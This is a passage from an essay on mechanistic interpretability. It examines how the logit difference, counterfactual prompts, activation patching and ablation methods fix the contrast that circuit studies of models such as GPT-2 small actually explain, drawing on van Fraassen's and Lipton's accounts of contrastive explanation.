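where P(singular | book) is the total probability of singular verbs after the original prompt, and so on. Each bracket compares outputs, and the subtraction between the brackets compares prompts. Now imagine a model that always favours singular verbs by 0.8. After "The book on the table", we could still ask why it favours singular verbs rather than plural ones. But the behaviour as defined would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so there would be nothing for a circuit to explain.

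Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit from a single run, without a second prompt. They start with the components that directly affect a chosen logit direction, such as the one for the right answer. For each attention head in the trace, they look for earlier components' signals whose removal would push the head's attention to a token below a threshold. This method still involves a contrast, but within a single run, because it explains why the head's attention to the token reaches the threshold rather than falling below it.

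### One prompt and an average over many

Wang and colleagues ask about an average, so an answer need not explain what the model does on any particular prompt. GPT-2 small gives the subject's name the higher logit in 0.7% of their sentences. The average logit difference is still 3.56, but the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John' here?" has a false topic for those sentences.

Averaging over prompts can hide a component's effect even when the model answers every prompt correctly. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit difference when the indirect object comes first in the sentence and subtracts 2 when it comes second. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the head's average effect is zero, although it changes the logit difference on every prompt. *Demystifying Variance* averages each edge's scores over the prompts before ranking edges by absolute value, so an edge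 with this pattern would score zero. Taking absolute values first, as Syed and colleagues did, would keep the edge but hide that it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

There is some evidence that real circuits vary in this way. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for individual IOI prompts form clusters that depend heavily on the order of the names, and that heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. *Demystifying Variance* reports a sharper split for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits for individual prompts overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. A circuit extracted from all the templates together might be a mixture that the model doesn't use on any single prompt.

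Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, notes that a mechanistic model can explain what a system is able to do, and can also explain a particular event if we add the conditions that started the mechanism. On this view, the IOI circuit and the prompt could together explain one completion. But this works only if the model uses that circuit on that prompt, which a high average score doesn't guarantee.

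### A question with many foils

The logit difference in IOI has only one foil, but other metrics have many. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 different nouns in the place of "war". GPT-2 small should continue with two digits above 32. Suppose that it continues with 45. The question about this prompt is:

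> Why does GPT-2 small continue with an ending later than 32, rather than with any ending from 00 to 32? The comparison is the same sentence with the start year 1701, and the answer may cite only what attention heads and MLP layers do.

The topic covers 67 possible endings, and the contrast class has 33 foils. The foils change with the prompt, so a start year ending in 02 would give only three, and one ending in 98 would give 99. The main metric, the probability of the later endings minus that of the foils, averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

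The counterfactual start year always ends in 01. After "1701", every ending from 02 upwards is correct, so the comparison mainly identifies what makes the model avoid 02 to 32 when the start year is 1732. It is less informative about why the model avoids 00 and 01, which are wrong after both prompts.

Hanna and colleagues' answer consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, which pass on the start year, and the last four MLP layers, which together raise the probability of later years. When they ran the rest of the model on the counterfactual prompts, the metric was still 72.7%, or about 89% of the full model's score. They also measured the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. For the 1732 prompt, this corresponds to asking why 33 rather than 31, with only one foil. The circuit scored 8% on this second metric, above the full model's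 average of 6%, although it had scored below the full model on the first.

Neither metric helps explain why the model chose 45 rather than 90. GPT-2 small does assign some correct endings more probability than others, and its probabilities drop off about 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that it learned from its training data how long wars and dynasties usually last. Gijsbers points out that an explanation of a more specific fact also explains a less specific one. Explaining why the model chose 45 rather than 20 would therefore also explain why it chose something later than 32 rather than 20. But an explanation of the less specific fact doesn't necessarily explain the more specific one, and the circuit is tested only on the less specific fact.

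Hanna and colleagues checked whether their answer carried over to other topics. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences where something "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the last two digits, and 88.9% on sentences about price ranges. On a list of rising numbers it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The model also used the circuit where it shouldn't have. Given "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it predicted years that were too late. Because the model got these sentences wrong, we can't ask why it was right about them, but the circuit helps to explain the error.

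### Whether circuits answer how-questions

Researchers mostly describe their aim with the word "how". Hanna and colleagues ask how GPT-2 computes greater-than, and Wang and colleagues ask how GPT-2 small implements IOI. One might therefore object that a theory of why-questions is the wrong tool. Philosophers who study mechanisms distinguish between explaining how something came about and explaining how it works. To explain how a system works, they identify its parts, what each part does and how the parts are organised, which is a fair description of a circuit study. Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), supports the objection somewhat, since it classifies what-if questions as how-questions. A patching experiment answers a what-if question, such as what the model would output if a particular head had the activation from another prompt.

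"How does GPT-2 small do this?" has no definite answer until we specify what "this" is. It might mean predicting a name at all, or picking the right name out of two. We also need a comparison to decide which components belong to the mechanism, since most of the network is active on every prompt. Zero ablation and mean ablation make different comparisons, and can pick out different components. Finally, we have to decide whether the answer should describe heads, neurons or whole layers. A how-question therefore needs a behaviour, a comparison and a kind of admissible fact, much as a why-question needs a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation.

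The reply shows that how-questions about circuits need the same specifications as why-questions, but not that the two have the same answers. A contrastive answer can leave out whatever is the same in both cases, as Miller's answer leaves out the bee's six legs, but an account of how the system works should include those shared features. The IOI circuit contains no MLP layers, but GPT-2 small can't do the task without them, so they belong in a full account of how it does IOI, whether or not they help distinguish "Mary" from "John".

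We can also answer a why-question and leave the how-question open. Van Fraassen allows the core of an answer to describe a mechanism in as much detail as we like, but his test is whether the core favours the topic over the foils, and a bare list of components might pass it. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP layers 9 to 11 directly compute greater-than, and that ten neurons in layer 10 together roughly compute it, although no single neuron does. They can cite these layers to explain why the model favours later years over earlier ones, but they could not say conclusively how the layers compare the years. The input to the layers is neatly ordered by start year, which suggested that the model relies on this ordering. Yet when they removed the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, the main metric fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

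## How the logit difference fixes a contrast between outputs

The question behind the IOI circuit has "John" as its only foil because Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the difference between two logits. This follows from the softmax function, which gives a token *v* with logit z(*v*) the probability

p(*v*) = exp(z(*v*)) / S,

where S is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. Every token has the same S, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

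log [p(Mary) / p(John)] = z(Mary) − z(John)

The logit difference is therefore the log odds of "Mary" against "John". Other tokens affect these two probabilities only through the softmax denominator S, which cancels in their ratio.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, and after some prompt their logits are 5 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 4 for "the". The table shows what happens if a component changes one or two of these logits.

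| Change | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | p(Mary) | p(either name) | p(Mary), given either name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.755 | 0.881 |
| Add 2 to both names | 7, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.958 | 0.881 |
| Add 2 to "Mary" | 7, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Subtract 2 from "John" | 5, 1, 4 | 4 | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.982 |

In each row, p(Mary) is the product of the last two columns. The probability that the next token is either "Mary" or "John" bears on "Why a name?", and the probability of "Mary" given that it is one of the two bears on "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" A logit difference of *d* fixes the second probability at 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)) but does not determine the first.

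A component that adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.665 to 0.844 but leaves the logit difference at 2. It helps to explain why the model produces a name, but not why that name is "Mary" rather than "John". Real components seldom add exactly the same amount to both names. One that added 2 to "Mary" and 1.5 to "John" would raise the logit difference by 0.5, so it would help to explain both, though mostly the first.

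The same separation applies to GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, its average logit difference is 3.56 and its average probability for the right name is 49%. On a sentence with exactly these values, the subject's name has a probability of about 1.4%. A circuit that fully explained the logit difference would therefore still leave unexplained the roughly half of the probability that goes to other tokens.

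We can also express the contrast as a direction in the residual stream. The model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the final stream, *x*, with a fixed vector for that token, its unembedding vector *u*. Hence

z(Mary) − z(John) = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · *x*.

Since *x* is the sum of the components' outputs, each component's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of its output with u(Mary) − u(John). These contributions add up exactly to the logit difference only if we hold fixed the normalisation step that rescales the stream before the model computes the logits.

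### The foils in other metrics

Other metrics bring in other foils, as we can see by adding 2 to both names again and recording how each metric responds.

| Metric | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | "Mary" with "John" | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | "Mary" with every other token | 0.665 | 0.844 |
| Log-odds of "Mary" | "Mary" with all other tokens together | 0.69 | 1.69 |
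| Probability of "Mary" minus probability of "John" | "Mary" with "John", but sensitive to "the" | 0.575 | 0.730 |
| Logit of "Mary" minus average logit of the wrong tokens | "Mary" with the average of "John" and "the" | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| KL divergence from the original distribution | The original distribution with any other | 0 | 0.25 |

S does not cancel when probabilities are subtracted instead of logits, so the difference still depends on how much probability goes to other tokens. The main metric of the Greater-Than study has this problem because it subtracts one total probability from another. A component that raised every two-digit ending equally would raise this metric, although it would not favour 45 over 20. The log of the ratio between the two totals would have excluded such components.

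Researchers who study multiple-choice questions can subtract the average logit of the wrong options from the logit of the correct one. The resulting score compares the correct option's probability with the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, so it can hide a close rival. If the correct option A and the wrong option B both have logits of 4, while C and D have logits of 0, the wrong options average 1.33 and A scores 2.67, even though A and B are equally probable. Van Fraassen's minimum odds, the odds on the topic against its strongest rival, would be 1 here. A component could also raise the score by 1 by subtracting 3 from D's logit, even though D's probability was already below 1%.

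With KL divergence, the topic is the whole output distribution, and the foils are all the other distributions the model might have produced. Any component that changes any token's probability can affect the metric, including one that only shifts probability between "the" and "a". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for comparing full outputs rather than studying one task. KL divergence is also never negative, so a value of 0.25 could mean that the change made "Mary" more likely or less likely.

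Two metrics can have the same foil and still behave differently. The probability of "Mary", its logarithm and its log-odds all compare "Mary" with the rest of the vocabulary, but they respond differently once the model is confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) analyzes this difference for methods that trace predictions to training data. As the correct token's logit rises, its log-probability increases at a rate of 1 − p, which approaches zero as p approaches 1, while its log-odds increase at a constant rate of 1. Circuit methods that rely on gradients, such as edge attribution patching, should face the same problem with log-probability. At p = 0.99, a component that raises the correct token's logit would get only a hundredth of the score it would get with log-odds.

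### Reasons for using the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, because doing so adds little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, partly because it measures a contrast, so researchers can exclude what they don't want to measure by choosing which logits to compare.

Their other reasons concern scale. Components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, but it can't easily do the same to the probability. Imagine a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. On an IOI prompt it always adds 1 to the logit difference, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the rest of the model. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability to 0.7% if it started at 0.1%, and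 to 73% if it started at 27%.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequences with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability. After that layer, the log-probability of the right answer levels off even though the model's preference, as measured by the logit difference, is still growing. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit passes that of the last competing token, and is insensitive to everything else. Metrics like rank or accuracy can therefore make one of many contributors seem decisive because it happened to push the answer over a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy a good fit for testing whether the model still gets the answer right with a finished circuit.

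The logit difference can also mislead. It rises by 2 whether a component adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" or subtracts 2 from the logit for "John", but in the three-token example the probability of "Mary" is 0.936 in the first case and 0.721 in the second. Both components properly answer the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?". But a reader who takes the result to show how the model finds "Mary" would be wrong in the second case, where the component only lowers the logit for "John".

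The problem is worse when researchers patch activations into a counterfactual run. Suppose the original prompt gives a logit difference of 2 and the counterfactual, which swaps the names, gives −2. A patch that breaks the model, making every token equally probable, moves the difference from −2 to 0. It appears to restore half of the original behaviour, although it carries no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the broken model would give "Mary" a probability of 0.00002, so the damage would be obvious.

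### Where probability and logit difference disagree

The choice between probability and logit difference had already affected published results when Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One of their tests was on factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Earlier work, using probability, had concluded that the model retrieves a fact about a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, in MLP layers at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda restored original activations in groups of five neighbouring MLP layers, at each token position, and recorded both metrics.

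They then summed the effects across layers at the subject's last token and divided by the corresponding sum at its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token mattered more.

| How they altered the prompt | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's token vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

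With a replaced subject, both metrics rank the last token highest, though its lead is much smaller under the logit difference. The order reverses only with noise. The foil also makes least sense for the noisy prompt, because noise doesn't favor any particular wrong answer, whereas "The Colosseum" makes the model more likely to answer "Rome". Zhang and Nanda reused "Rome" as the foil for the noisy prompt to keep the comparison fair.

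These figures show that the conclusion depends on the metric, but they don't show that the choice of foils is the reason. Moving from the probability of "Paris" to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" replaces a large set of foils with one and an exponential scale with a linear one. Either change could shrink the last token's lead. Also measuring the log-odds of "Paris" would have helped to separate the two effects, because log-odds keep the large set of foils but remove most of the distortion of scale.

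In another of Zhang and Nanda's tests, probability clearly failed as a metric because of its scale. They looked for heads in the IOI circuit by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and then restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Probability missed 11.10. After the replacement, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and detection required a fall of 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda substituted three unrelated names instead, the average probability was only 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

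Zhang and Nanda's argument for the logit difference depends on the contrast. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names and say that it "should not be viewed as part of the IOI circuit", even though it is important. This conclusion is right for the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" but not for "Why a name?"

### Contrasts in explanations that cite input words

Researchers have used the same subtraction to find which words in a prompt matter, rather than which components. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this for text classifiers by projecting the model's representation of a text so that it kept only what distinguishes two labels. They could then identify which label a feature of the text was useful for, and against which alternative.

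*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extends the idea to language models, where the next word has tens of thousands of foils. One example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Standard methods usually pick out the last word, "from", because it rules out most of the vocabulary by requiring a verb ending in "-ing". That answers "Why 'barking'?" but not "Why 'barking' rather than 'crying'?", since both verbs fit. The contrastive method picks out "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking", since "stop" suits an activity people dislike, such as barking.

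To get these results, Yin and Neubig modified three existing methods in the same way. One method computes the gradient of the target word's score with respect to each input word's vector. They took the gradient of the target's score minus the foil's score instead:

g*(xᵢ) = ∇ [q(target | x) − q(foil | x)], with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the vector for the *i*th input word and q is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. The second method multiplies this gradient by the input vector. The third deletes an input word and measures how much the gap between target and foil changes.

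They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". In each pair, a rule of grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Here it is "teenagers", because the pronoun must agree with it. The contrastive versions generally ranked the relevant word higher than the ordinary versions did, on both GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo. The ordinary versions did not always beat random scores.

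Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without any explanation. Explanations that multiplied the gradient by the input raised this to 64.0% in the ordinary version and 65.6% in the contrastive one, and explanations based on deletion raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report that the advantage of the contrastive versions is statistically significant, but it is only about 1.5 points. Most of it came from sentences where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, and even there the students were right only 52% of the time, barely above chance. The test also suits contrastive explanations, because choosing between two words is itself a contrastive task.

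Their last experiment supports van Fraassen's account more directly. They took common words as targets, used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils, and grouped together the foils for which the model relied on similar evidence. For the target "black", one group was mainly other colours, such as "white", "red" and "green", and another was mainly words for places and peoples, such as "Asian", "English" and "California". The words that explained the same target therefore varied with the foil. For the target "he", the foils "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to predict "he" over any of them.

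### The baseline in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced a way of finding circuits that needs neither a named foil nor a counterfactual prompt. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers using features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they replace the MLP layers with these features and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, which makes every direct interaction between features linear. The result is an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the logits of likely next tokens.

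An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a fixed connection strength. It therefore measures the feature's contribution compared with when that feature is inactive, rather than with a second prompt.

For the output, the comparison is with the average token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, who use the same algorithm, define a token's output node by its unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector of the vocabulary. The node for "Mary" thus represents

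z(Mary) − (average logit of all tokens).

Adding 1 to every logit would raise a single-logit metric without changing any probability. Subtracting the average logit solves this problem, but it makes every token in the vocabulary a foil with equal weight, however absurd that token would be as a continuation. If a feature adds 2 to the logits of both names in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average rises by only 0.00008, so the node for "Mary" rises by almost 2, while the logit difference between the names doesn't change. Attribution graphs therefore give full credit to features that favour names in general.

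In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Some of the features contributing to this output represent the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and these help to explain why the model outputs "DAG" rather than another string of letters. Others indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym. These help to explain why the model continues with an acronym at all, but they would support a different string just as well. The graph contains both kinds of feature, and readers have to interpret the features to tell them apart.

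Hanna and Ameisen encountered the same mixture when they studied whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. They found features for the planned word that promote "an", but only a small proportion of the total influence on the output passed through them. They suggest that much of the rest passes through features that detect that an article is needed and raise "a" and "an" together. If so, the small proportion is not evidence that planning matters little to the choice between "a" and "an", because the total also includes influence on whether the model outputs an article at all.

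Hanna and Ameisen's interventions bore more directly on the choice between "a" and "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the right article less probable when it was "an" but had almost no effect when it was "a". This makes sense if the model produces "a" by default and "an" only when something specific promotes it. They also considered whether the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly, while a separate mechanism raises the logits of both articles. When they tested this by changing the planning features and holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through later ones, such as features that promote a particular article.

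The way researchers simplify these graphs reinforces the lack of contrast between outputs. A raw graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank each node by its influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probabilities of the output tokens. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. Because they use absolute values, a feature that raises two rival tokens equally counts towards both, whereas in a logit difference the two effects would cancel.

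Researchers can restore the contrast with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs that lets users start from the difference between two logits. Because the edges are linear, a feature's direct contribution to that difference is its edge to the target minus its edge to the foil, and the average logit cancels. But the foil needs an output node, and by default the library creates nodes only for the ten most probable tokens, or for fewer if fewer are enough to make up 95% of the probability. When one token has more than 95% of the probability, the default graph has only one output node, and users have to add the foil themselves.

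## How counterfactual prompts fix a contrast between inputs

A circuit study uses the counterfactual prompt to set which inputs it compares, as it uses the logit difference for outputs. If a component's original activation z₁ equals its replacement z₂ from the counterfactual prompt, patching it has no effect, however much the model depends on it. Edge attribution patching also misses such components, because it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, which is zero.

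Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that identify the landmark and recall where it is. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model represents the language of the prompt, but may miss the recall of the fact, which is the same in both languages. Neither comparison would find a component that represents that the sentence is about a location, because all three sentences are. Patching may therefore miss a component because the model relies on it for both prompts.

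### Lipton's difference condition

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a "difference condition" on answers to contrastive questions, and it fits patching well. Under this condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q happened must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q not happening. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, provided that Jones didn't have syphilis.

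Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases share every possible cause but one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, Mill infers that it is a cause. Lipton adds that the second case is a substitute. We would like to compare Smith with himself in a world as similar as possible to ours in which he never got paresis, but we can't observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead.

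Patching comes much closer to the comparison Lipton wanted. Smith and Jones differ in many ways, but researchers can run the same network twice with the same weights and change only one word of the prompt. They can then copy an activation from one run into the other to test whether a difference between the runs is a cause of the difference in output.

Lipton admitted that he had no general account of which absent event counts as the corresponding one. His example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. This is a good explanation only if Oxford hadn't invited him, and the lack of an invitation from Cambridge is irrelevant. In a network, the natural counterpart of an activation is the same component's activation at the same token position, but this works only if the two prompts line up token by token. Replacing a one-token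 name with a two-token name shifts every later token by one position. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps a generated pair of prompts only if both have the same structure. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit discovery, similarly filters out pairs that don't align.

Lipton also left open what an explanation requires when the two cases differ in several causes, some of which work against each other. This is normal in a transformer, where changing one word can alter activations at that position and all later ones. Researchers measure the effect of each component and keep those above a threshold, so whether a component belongs to the answer becomes a matter of degree.

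### A toy network with two circuits

Suppose that a network does the IOI task with three components:

- A adds 3 to the logit of every name.
- B adds 1 to the logit of the first name in the prompt.
- C subtracts 2 from the logit of any name that occurs twice.

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the logit for "Mary" is 3 + 1 = 4 and the logit for "John" is 3 − 2 = 1, so the logit difference is 3. The table shows the logit difference after five counterfactual prompts, and how much it rises when we restore one component's original output.

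| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Logit difference | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| John, Mary, John | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| John, Mary, Mary | −3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mary, John, Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the counterfactual repeats "Mary" instead of "John", C lowers "Mary" to 2 and leaves "John" at 3. Restoring C moves the penalty of 2 from "Mary" back to "John", which raises the difference between them by 4. B adds 1 to "Mary" on both prompts, so restoring it changes nothing, and the circuit consists of C alone. If the counterfactual uses three new names, neither B nor C affects "Mary" or "John", and the difference between them is 0. Restoring C then raises the difference by 2 and restoring B raises it by 1, so the circuit contains both.

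Both circuits are correct, because they answer different questions. The circuit with C alone explains why the network prefers "Mary" when the prompt repeats "John" but prefers "John" when the prompt repeats "Mary". B favours "Mary" in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. The circuit with B and C explains why the network prefers "Mary" after this sentence but has no preference between the two names after a sentence about other people.

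Swapping only the first two names gives a circuit that contains only B, and anyone who saw only this result might conclude that the network does not use repetition. The right answer is still "Mary" after the swap, but the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, and attribution patching needs only a change in the metric. *CircuitKIT* therefore goes too far in claiming that an edit which preserves the answer gives attribution patching no signal. Wang and colleagues used a swap of this kind to separate the position of the first "John" from the word itself.

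A never appears in a circuit because the logit difference cancels its contribution. Changing the metric to the logit for "Mary" alone wouldn't help, because A does the same thing on all six prompts. To detect A, we would need both a comparison case in which A is inactive and a metric that responds to A.

### The counterfactuals in MIB

If researchers test two circuit-finding methods on different counterfactuals, they may be comparing answers to different questions. To prevent this, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave every original prompt a fixed set of counterfactuals in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They write that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on MIB, describes the same fixed pairs of prompts and counterfactuals.

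For IOI, each prompt has eight counterfactuals. Seven apply one or more of three changes: replacing both names, swapping the first two names, and switching which person acts in the last clause. The eighth, called ABC, replaces only the second mention of the repeated name, and the benchmark uses it to evaluate circuits. For example, one prompt mentions Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to". Its ABC counterfactual changes only the last "Nick" to "Bob".

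*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also uses the label ABC, but for a prompt with three names chosen independently of the original. In the toy table, MIB's version corresponds to the last row, where restoring B gains nothing, and the other version corresponds to the row with three new names, where restoring B gains 1. Two studies could therefore both report using ABC counterfactuals and disagree about B without either being wrong.

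The metric in MIB compares the right answer to the original prompt with the right answer to the counterfactual. An ABC prompt has no right answer, so this rule doesn't provide a foil for IOI. The choice of foil affects the result when MIB's ABC prompt is applied to the toy network. With "John" as the foil, the logit difference is 3 on the original and 1 on the counterfactual, so there is a difference to explain. With "Bob" as the foil, it is 1 on both, and no component has any effect.

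In the arithmetic task, the counterfactuals range from broad to narrow. For a prompt such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", the baseline experiments mainly replace both numbers at random. This should reveal components that process either number, but not those that register only that the task is addition. Other counterfactuals change one digit, but they don't always isolate that digit. Changing 27 to 24 also removes the carry from the ones column and so changes the tens digit of the answer.

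The multiple-choice questions separate working out an answer from expressing it. One of them states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists four options. Changing the colour in the statement changes which option is right. Relabelling the options as 1 to 4 instead of A to D leaves "brown" as the right colour but changes the symbol the model must produce. Patching with the relabelled prompt should find the components that handle the symbols, but could miss those that work out the colour.

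### What each kind of corruption holds fixed

Altering words is one of several ways to produce a replacement activation, and each way leaves different information in place.

| Method | Source of the replacement | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | A similar prompt with one or more words changed | Everything the two prompts share |
| Gaussian noise | The original prompt, with random noise added to some token vectors | The other words in the prompt |
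| Mean ablation | An average over a set of prompts | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Nothing that the component contributed |

Token replacement gives the most precise contrast, but only if researchers pair the prompts carefully. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that the Greater-Than dataset has a single template, so any two prompts differ only in the event and the year. IOI has many templates, and two prompts picked at random may differ at nearly every position. Patching between them would also pick up components that process sentence structure, the place and the object. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) also found that circuits perform better when the two IOI prompts share the same place and object.

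Carefully matched pairs of prompts may not exist for more ordinary text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives the example of swapping the order of two sentences. This is a small change for a reader, but it changes the token at many positions, so patching can't isolate the effect of the order.

Researchers who use Gaussian noise don't need to write a second prompt. However, adding noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" might remove the information that the subject is a landmark, as well as which landmark it is. The comparison also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than in the study that introduced the method.

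The effect of **mean ablation** depends on the set of prompts that researchers average over. Suppose that 100 names each come first equally often in the toy network's prompts. B's average output then adds 0.01 to the logit of each name. This doesn't favour "Mary" over "John", so ablating B lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2. If "Mary" came first in every prompt, B's average output would equal its original output, and ablating B would not change the logit difference.

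**Zero ablation** uses no second prompt, so it is hard to fit into Lipton's condition. Lipton concedes that the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. In one of his exceptions, a particle swerves instead of moving in a straight line because it passed through a field, and the foil is what would have happened without the field. Zero ablation similarly compares the network with itself minus one component. It is the only method in the table that could reveal A using prompts that all call for a name. If we scored the toy network by the logit for "Mary", zeroing A would lower the score from 4 to 1. But zero has no special meaning for a component in a real network, and the component might never output it. Part of the effect could therefore come from putting later components in a state they don't normally encounter.

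### Patching in either direction

In the toy network, restoring C in the run with "Mary" repeated raises the logit difference by 4, and corrupting C in the original run lowers it by 4. The effects are equal in size because the components' contributions add up. When one component depends on another, noising (patching counterfactual activations into the original run) and denoising (patching original activations into the counterfactual run) can pick out different components.

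Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how noising and denoising can find different components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. The counterfactual is a pair of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head doesn't restore "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" by itself, because the neuron's original activation already reflects everything that came before it. A researcher who only denoised would therefore report a circuit of one neuron and miss the head.

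Noising and denoising answer different questions about the same pair of prompts. Noising tests which differences the model needs to output "Prize" on the original prompt, and denoising tests which would be enough to produce "Prize" on the counterfactual. Miller's definition of a contrastive answer requires the complete set of differences, which passes both tests. A single difference may be necessary without being sufficient or, when components are redundant, sufficient without being necessary.

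A narrower counterfactual can make the results agree. If only "Nobel" changes and "Peace" stays, the neuron already has one of its two inputs, and restoring the head should bring back "Prize". If only "Peace" changes, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching in either direction doesn't reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process.

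Direction also matters when researchers test a whole circuit. If they run the model on the counterfactual prompt and restore every component in the circuit, information from the original prompt can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains. Running the original prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents this, so a good score shows that the circuit's own connections can carry the information.

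### Counterfactuals for repeats in proteins

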